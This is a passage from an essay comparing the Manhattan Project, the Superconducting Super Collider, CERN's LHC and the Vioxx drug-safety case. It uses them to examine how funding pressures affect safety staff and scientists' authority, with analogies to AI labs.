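Still, the people responsible for the expensive plant were more cautious than many of the scientists, and they were right. Managers of capital are therefore not always the reckless side. These managers had good reason to be cautious, because they couldn't easily enlarge the reactor once they had built the shield. According to a Nuclear Museum account, the change was made just before the shield blocks were due to leave for Hanford.

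But DuPont was guarding against a failure to produce plutonium. Its extra tubes protected the investment and helped the army get its bomb. An AI lab's finance chief might similarly pay for a test that could keep an expensive training run from failing, but resist one that could only stop the lab from selling the finished model. The Hanford case is therefore better evidence that capital encourages reliability than that it encourages restraint.

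### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

A few months after Hanford began producing plutonium, some of the Chicago scientists tried to influence how the army would use it. On 2 June 1945 Compton told the laboratory's staff about the conclusions of the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb. His briefing led to a burst of activity in Chicago, according to Atomic Archive.

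Nine days later a committee of seven scientists sent the secretary of war a report (reproduced in Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*). James Franck chaired the committee, which included Leo Szilard, another Chicago physicist. They opposed using the bomb on a city and proposed demonstrating it first (Wellerstein, 2012, *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*). They feared an arms race and wanted the government to treat the bomb as a matter of "long-range national policy rather than military expediency" (quoted in Vaynman, 2005).

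Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its view that there was no alternative to using the bomb, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*. A petition by Szilard against using the bomb, which 70 Manhattan Project scientists signed in July, also failed, according to Gnomon Chronicles' *Franck Report (nonfiction)*. It had to go up through the army, and Truman seems not to have seen it before the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. When the government released the Franck Report in early 1946, project officials insisted on censoring some passages.

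The dissenters could put their objections in writing, and they got a report to Washington, but they had no veto and secrecy prevented them from appealing to the public. They had also lost most of their bargaining power. The plants were running and Chicago had done its main job, so their resignations would probably have delayed the project very little.

Some evidence suggests that the money itself created pressure to use the bomb. Szilard later recalled taking his worries to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, in May 1945. By his account, Byrnes replied that the project had spent $2 billion and Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. This is one man's memory of a conversation that had gone badly for him.

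The war is still a better explanation for the outcome than the bomb's cost, because officials would have wanted to end the war whether the bomb had cost $2 billion or $2 million. Physicists also disagreed among themselves, so the dispute wasn't simply between scientists and the people who controlled the money. Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, the four scientists who advised the Interim Committee, reported on 16 June that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war.

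Historians also differ on how expensive experiments affected physicists' power. *Neutrino Physics in Historical Context* (2019) argues that Big Science took away scientists' autonomy, including the right to choose their research priorities, instruments and colleagues. But Kevles, in *Good-bye to the SSC* (1995), writes that American physicists came out of the war with government money given "largely on faith" and with unusual freedom from political control. Both may be right, since a few leading physicists can gain influence in Washington while most of their colleagues lose control over their daily work.

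### The Superconducting Super Collider

That faith ended with the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), a machine designed to smash protons together in an 87-kilometre ring under Texas. American particle physicists proposed it in 1983, partly because they feared Europe was overtaking them. They hoped to find the Higgs boson, a particle that helps explain why other particles have mass.

The table combines estimates from Kevles with those discussed in Riordan, *Roy Schwitters*, the historian Michael Riordan's interviews with the SSC's director.

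| Date | Estimated cost | What it covered or what had changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1983 | $1bn to $3bn | Early figures, before detailed design |
| By 1988 | $4.4bn | The accelerator and its tunnel |
| 1989 | $5.9bn | The same machine, with detectors and inflation |
| 1990 | $8.2bn | Design changes to improve quality and reliability |
| May 1993 | Almost $11bn | A plan to spread construction over three more years |

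The rise from $4.4 billion to $5.9 billion came mostly from a change in what people counted. The next rise, of about 40%, came from an attempt to make the machine work better. Wolfgang Panofsky, a senior physicist, suggested saving hundreds of millions of dollars by reducing the collision energy from 40 to 35 trillion electron volts. Nearly everyone else disagreed, and in 1990 a panel of physicists unanimously kept the higher energy.

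Those physicists were not entirely free to choose. Riordan (2016) argues that 40 TeV was mainly a political choice, although its supporters presented it as a scientific necessity. They had won the government's support by promising to leap ahead of Europe, and a smaller collider would have been too close to what the European laboratory CERN could build. The promise that raised the money later limited the science, which is an example of what Weinberg feared.

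### The physicists lose control of the SSC

Particle physicists had never run a project of this size. Riordan, in *Building the Superconducting Super Collider, 1989-1993*, explains that the government and the universities' association responsible for the SSC therefore turned to companies and managers from the defence industry. Many such managers were looking for work as the Cold War ended. Edward Siskin became general manager, and Thomas Bush ran the division that made the magnets.

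The energy secretary, James Watkins, had Siskin put into the management in late 1990 to "wrest control of the project from the high-energy physicists", in Riordan's words. The newcomers were used to building weapons and ships. The Pentagon required large projects to have a system for tracking costs and schedules, and the lack of one here was one of the newcomers' main disputes with the physicists.

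Watkins had a point, since the SSC had gone through four project managers before John Rees, an accelerator physicist, took over in January 1992, according to AIP's *The Life of the LHC and the Death of the SSC*. Rees and Siskin worked well together and finally got a tracking system running. Their success suggests that the project needed both kinds of expertise and that physicists remained among its leaders. The director, Roy Schwitters, was also a physicist.

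The change made it harder to recruit more physicists. Many senior physicists who had designed the SSC stayed in their university jobs, partly because they didn't want to move their families to Texas. Riordan thinks the presence of defence engineers at high levels put off others. This left the project with fewer physicists who could have taken back control.

The managers did not hold their new power for long. In June 1992 the House of Representatives voted 232 to 181 to end the SSC, but the Senate saved it. In October 1993 the House voted against it again, by 282 to 143, and the decision held. The government had already spent about $2 billion on the project. Congress had controlled the scarce resource, money, all along, and both the physicists and their new managers depended on its vote each year.

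Other physicists helped defeat the SSC. In 1990 Congress capped the growth of research spending, so more money for the project could mean less for other researchers. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied solid materials, complained that particle physics got about ten times as much money per researcher as other fields. Groups of researchers inside AI labs compete for chips in a similar way.

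The loss of control probably wasn't the main reason for the cancellation. Kevles emphasises the end of the Cold War, after which physicists could no longer justify their budgets by pointing to the Soviet Union. The project also needed $1.7 billion from foreign governments, but by 1992 it had a promise of only $50 million, from India. Poor management then made it easier for opponents to say that costs were out of control.

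### CERN's collider as a comparison

Physicists can stay in charge of very expensive experiments, as they did at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva. Its cost grew from 2.8 billion to 4.3 billion Swiss francs, and the total approached $10 billion including labour and contributions in kind. A physicist, Lyndon Evans, managed the project, and its engineers ultimately reported to physicists. Physicists used the collider to discover the Higgs boson in 2012.

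Riordan gives much of the credit to CERN's council, which represents the member governments and usually decides by consensus. The LHC didn't depend on a yearly vote in Congress, and politicians couldn't summon its director to explain an overrun. More than 20 countries had committed money before CERN approved the full project in 1996. Scientists in other fields could raise objections through their own governments before approval, whereas the SSC's critics had to object in public.

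The two projects also differed in ways other than governance. CERN already had a tunnel, and it built the LHC more slowly than the Americans had planned to build the SSC. Its staff had spent decades building accelerators, so they could do much of the work that the SSC needed outside managers to do. Riordan is a physicist and may be inclined to think that physicists make the best managers. But physicists stayed in charge of the LHC even though its cost rose steeply, so expense alone can't explain why they lost control of the SSC.

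## Drug companies and their regulator: who pays for safety work

Drug companies are a closer comparison for AI labs than the physics laboratories, which had nothing to sell. A drug company makes its money from what its researchers develop, employs people to find out whether its products harm anyone, and spends heavily for years before a drug earns anything.

Economists disagree about how much it costs to develop a drug. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) puts the average cost of an approved drug at $2.56 billion. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about half that.

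| | DiMasi and colleagues | Mulcahy and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs | 106, chosen at random | 38 that US regulators approved in 2019 |
| Cost data | Survey of 10 companies | Public accounts of 268 companies |
| Return that investors could have earned elsewhere | 10.5% a year | 8.1% a year |
| Average cost per drug | $2.56bn (2013 dollars) | $1.31bn (2019 dollars) |

Outsiders can't check the figures that the ten companies supplied. The industry argues that lower drug prices would ruin research, so the companies had a reason to report high costs. The rate of return matters too. If a company spends $100 million ten years before approval, the two studies would count it as

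$100 million × 1.105¹⁰ ≈ $271 million and

$100 million × 1.081¹⁰ ≈ $218 million.

Failed drugs add even more to the cost of development. Mulcahy and colleagues found that the median direct cost of developing a drug was $150 million. Including forgone returns raised the median to $193 million, and adding a share of the cost of failures raised it to $708 million. The average is much higher than the median because a few drugs cost far more than the rest. Leaving out two of the 38 drugs lowers the average to $950 million.

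Even $2.56 billion would pay for less than three weeks of the compute that OpenAI expected to buy in 2026. But a successful drug has to cover the cost of all the failed ones before its patent expires, so one product can end up supporting a whole company. Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor brought in over $10 billion in 2007, a fifth of the company's revenue and a larger share of its profits, according to Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* (2008). A safety warning about such a drug threatens the budget of every department, including research.

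### Vioxx and the VIGOR trial

Merck launched its painkiller Vioxx in the United States in 1999, a few months after Pfizer launched a rival, Celebrex. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause ulcers and bleeding, and Merck wanted to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. Its VIGOR trial gave Vioxx to 4,047 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and naproxen to 4,029, for a median of nine months.

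Vioxx relieved pain about as well as naproxen and roughly halved the number of stomach problems. The heart attacks went the other way:

| | Vioxx | Naproxen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious stomach complications, such as heavy bleeding | 16 | 37 |
| Heart attacks | 20 | 4 |

Patients on Vioxx had 21 fewer serious stomach complications and 16 more heart attacks. Deaths from heart disease and strokes were equally common in both groups, at 0.2%.

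Bombardier, Laine and colleagues published the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in November 2000, in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*. They gave the heart attack rates as 0.4% with rofecoxib and 0.1% with naproxen, but presented the difference as a reduction with naproxen. Merck likewise said in press releases that naproxen protected the heart (Michigan Public, 2005).

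That was possible, because naproxen makes blood less likely to clot, as aspirin does. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether one drug was helping or the other was doing harm. But if Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented

1 − 4 ÷ 20 = 80%

of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. With so few cases the true figure could have been much lower. The trial's margin of error allowed for a risk only 1.68 times as high with Vioxx, and naproxen could explain that by preventing about 40%.

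The published article counted only 17 of the 20 heart attacks. In *Expression of Concern*, the journal's editors Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005) wrote that at least two of the article's authors had known about the other three heart attacks four and a half months before publication. Someone had also deleted other data on heart problems two days before Merck's team first submitted the manuscript. The researchers later said they had stopped counting heart attacks a month before they stopped collecting other data.

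Even with only 17 cases counted, the risk was more than four times as high, so the omission didn't hide the danger. It mattered more for patients with no existing heart trouble, because all three missing cases were in that group and the article reported no significant difference for them. With the missing cases included, the difference was still not significant, but the ratio rose from 2.25 to 3.

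### What Merck's scientists and marketers wrote

The case of Merck's painkiller Vioxx is unusually well documented because lawsuits made public some 20 million pages of the company's internal papers. Edward Scolnick, who ran Merck's research, saw the results of the VIGOR trial in March 2000 and wrote that the cardiovascular events "are clearly there". But Merck told its sales staff not to mention VIGOR if a doctor asked about heart risks, and to show a pamphlet that put the risk of a fatal heart attack with other painkillers at eight times the risk with Vioxx. An expert at the US regulator later called the pamphlet "ridiculous".

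Scolnick also lost a dispute with the marketers over ADVANTAGE, another trial, which Merck ran in 1999 to get doctors used to prescribing Vioxx. The trial went ahead over his objection, according to the Los Angeles Times (2008). *Bad seed?* reports that one marketing employee wrote that it might be a "seeding study", the usual name for such a trial, but "let's not call it that". Kevin Hill and three colleagues studied the documents in 2008 and found that the marketing division had designed the trial, handled its data and concealed its role from the doctors and patients who took part, according to NEJM Clinician.

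Scolnick was protecting the drug from the marketers' mistakes and had as much to lose as they did if it failed, even though the episode looks like a research chief losing to commercial leaders, as the hypothesis predicts. He called such studies "extremely dangerous" because they could attract the regulator's attention. When the regulator proposed a label in October 2001 that mentioned the risk to the heart, he told a colleague that Merck would not accept it and called the officials "bastards".

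The handling of one death in ADVANTAGE also makes it harder to separate the scientists from the marketers. A 73-year-old woman on Vioxx died after complaining of chest pain. Eliav Barr, the Merck scientist who had to classify the death, thought a heart attack was the most likely cause, but said he could be persuaded to call the cause unknown. His superior preferred "unknown cause of death so that we don't raise concerns". Merck says the concern was that someone would ask why it hadn't identified the heart attack at once.

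Three other patients on Vioxx had died of heart problems in the trial, and none on naproxen. Doctors who testified for Vioxx patients said that a fourth death would have made the difference statistically significant. A simple count gives a closer result. If Vioxx made no difference and the two groups were the same size, all four deaths would still fall in the Vioxx group

(1 ÷ 2)⁴ ≈ 6%

of the time, slightly above the usual limit of 5%. For three deaths the figure is 12.5%. Barr had offered to give way before anyone overruled him, so a list of open disputes at Merck would have left this case out.

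### Withdrawal, settlement and Merck's defence

On 23 September 2004 a researcher phoned Merck about a trial testing whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. Patients on the drug were developing blood clots at twice the rate of those on a placebo. Naproxen couldn't explain this result, because nobody in the trial was taking it. A week later Merck withdrew Vioxx, which was earning the company $2.5 billion a year.

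*Author's Reply* (Kravitz, 2006) reports that more than 80 million people had taken Vioxx by then. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites an estimate that the drug may have caused up to 120,000 heart attacks and similar events in the United States. Merck fought the lawsuits one by one and won most of those that reached a jury, because it is very hard to prove that a drug caused a particular person's heart attack. In November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion, slightly less than two years of Vioxx sales, to settle most of the remaining claims, from about 50,000 people.

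Merck has always denied wrongdoing. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Heinley (2006) wrote for the company that any suggestion it had acted improperly was "simply false". According to MM+M, Merck's head of scientific affairs also disputed Hill's account of ADVANTAGE, saying that the trial did have scientific aims and that the critics had relied on a limited selection of documents.

Merck's fullest defence is a report by John Martin, a lawyer hired by a committee of its board to investigate. After 20 months, he found "no basis" for the claim that senior managers had knowingly put patients at risk to protect profits. He did find "poor judgment and errors", including public statements that played down the danger, according to FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, but Slams "Poor Judgment"*. Merck paid for the report, and a securities lawyer quoted in the Los Angeles Times'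 *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue* said its conclusion "cannot possibly be surprising". The director who led the committee replied that the company had not influenced the findings.

Merck's quick response in 2004 counts in its favour, because a company determined to sell Vioxx regardless of the harm would have looked for another explanation of the data. Its earlier failure looks more like a misplaced burden of proof. For four years Merck treated the drug as safe until someone could rule out every explanation other than harm from the drug. Nobody at the company had both a reason to run a trial that would do this and the power to insist on it.

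The pressure on Merck came from expected Vioxx sales and the race with Celebrex. The cost of capital explains little of this, since Merck was very profitable and had already spent the money to develop the drug. A company can therefore be reluctant to look for safety problems even when it needs no money from investors.

### Industry fees at the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug, and it is supposed to catch safety problems the company would prefer to overlook. It received the results of VIGOR, Merck's trial of Vioxx, in June 2000. The Vioxx label changed 22 months later, in April 2002, according to a statement at a Senate Finance Committee hearing. The statement included an accusation that the FDA had let Merck manipulate it. At the time, the FDA had no power to impose a new warning and had to negotiate the wording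 with the company.

The FDA also depended on drug companies for money. Since 1992 companies have paid the agency fees when they apply for approval, and in return it has promised to decide faster. Patients with serious diseases wanted this too, and had complained for years about slow reviews. The average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs.

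At first the law let the FDA spend drug companies' fees only on reviews. The staff who watched for harm from drugs already on sale had to rely on ordinary public funds. In 2002 Congress let the FDA use some of the fees for monitoring, but only for newly approved drugs in their first few years on the market.

In its 2006 report *The Future of Drug Safety*, the Institute of Medicine, an independent adviser to the US government on health, found that the FDA office that approved drugs also kept the authority to act on them afterwards. The drug-safety office could only advise. The approving office also had far more resources, and relations between the two were poor. The institute recommended that they share authority over safety decisions after approval, and preferred that taxpayers, rather than companies, pay for the FDA's safety work.

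Resource dependence theory predicts this, and a similar pattern appeared at the University of Illinois, where departments that brought in outside grants had more power. But the approving office had controlled the main decision long before the fees existed, so the fees probably widened an existing gap.

Drug companies pay the FDA's fee whether or not it approves the drug, so the fee doesn't buy an approval. Their influence comes from the review deadlines and from the fee law's expiry every five years, when the FDA has to negotiate with the industry over what the next round of fees will pay for. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that anyone can see a missed deadline, and Congress can quickly punish it with a budget cut. The damage from a hasty approval is uncertain and may take years to appear.

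### Approvals close to a deadline

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested in 2008 whether the deadlines had made drugs less safe. Of the drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline, 14% later needed the most serious kind of warning or left the market, compared with 3% of the others.

The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted several and said the agency's own records also had errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226, or about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few more could change the result substantially.

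Drugs approved near a deadline may also have been riskier from the start, because reviewers need longer to decide about a drug that worries them. Carpenter and a different group of colleagues found the same pattern in 2012 with more measures of harm. They suggested that hurried reviewers spend less time on the last stages, when they settle the label's warnings. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli then reanalysed the question with what they called a clean data set and found no robust or statistically significant link between approval near a deadline and harm. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in defending its deadlines, but the criticism that the earlier study left out obvious alternative causes is serious.

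Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that regulators around the world approve more drugs at the end of a month or year, and that these drugs later have more safety problems. This gives some support to the idea that haste does harm. Companies don't pay for these informal deadlines, so if the finding holds, an ordinary wish to finish pending work can have the effect that critics blame on industry money.

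The deadline studies are therefore weak evidence about dependence on funders. The restrictions on the fees are better evidence, because for ten years the fees funded the work that companies wanted done quickly and none of the work that might lead to a product being withdrawn.

### What changed in 2007

Three years after Merck withdrew Vioxx, Congress gave the FDA more power over drugs already on sale. The agency could now order companies to run further safety studies and change their labels, and it had to set up a system that actively searches for signs of harm. The same law removed the time limit on using fees for monitoring and added $225 million in fees for drug safety over five years.

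The FDA Amendments Act has had modest results. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, compared 560 drugs approved before and after the law. The time until the FDA's first safety action did not change significantly, although some kinds of action came sooner, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*. This finding is hard to interpret, since better checks before approval could leave fewer problems to find early. The FDA also seems reluctant to use its new powers. In the law's first ten years, it issued warnings but did not fine any company for failing to do a required safety study, according to RAPS.

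Industry fees still pay for both reviews and monitoring under the current agreement, which runs until September 2027. The FDA's safety staff now receive some of this money, but this also means that the companies they monitor partly fund their work.

Public money isn't secure either. In April 2025 the government cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA. The division that answered doctors' questions about drug safety and handled reports of harm lost at least three-quarters of its staff, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*.

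### Europe's qualified person

European law strengthens drug companies' internal safety staff. Every company that sells a drug in the European Union must have a "qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance" (monitoring drugs for harm). The EU expanded its drug-safety rules in 2010 and added detailed instructions in 2012, according to *Risk Management Plans*.

The qualified person must live and work in the EU, and the company must give regulators their name and contact details. This person is responsible for setting up and running the company's system for detecting harm, and answers regulators' questions about it at any hour. The 2012 rules require the company to give the qualified person enough authority to influence how that system works. Official guidance adds that they should have access to any information they consider relevant, including emerging safety concerns and clinical trial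 results.

A safety specialist at Merck with these rights could have asked for the full VIGOR count and the emails about the woman's death. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the rule gives the specialist the information that real authority requires, but not the formal authority to stop sales.

The qualified person may bring in no revenue and delay a good deal of it, but the company can't legally sell its drugs in Europe while the post is empty. This makes the post central to the company and impossible to abolish, which is usually not true of safety jobs elsewhere. The person in the post is easier to replace, because the company chooses and pays them and can appoint someone else. Israel limits that choice. Its qualified person must be a licensed pharmacist or doctor with at least two years' experience, and the health ministry must approve the appointment, according to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*.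 California's protections for AI safety staff who report a danger don't require a lab to employ any such staff.

There is little direct evidence that the European rule prevents harm. The EU changed many of its drug-safety rules at about the same time, so any later improvement could have several causes. An earlier, weaker form of the rule was in force when Merck sold Vioxx in Europe, and British patients were still taking the drug in 2004. *Evaluation of United Kingdom (UK)—Windsor Framework* notes that Britain has kept the requirement since it left the EU. This suggests that British regulators find it useful, at least because it gives them a known person to contact.

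*Matching safety to access* reports that multinational drug companies objected when Kenya drafted a similar law. One employee interviewed for the paper was responsible for drug safety in 42 African countries, and another had written to the regulator to say "we can't do that". The companies' opposition shows that the rule would have cost them something, but perhaps no more than a salary in each country.
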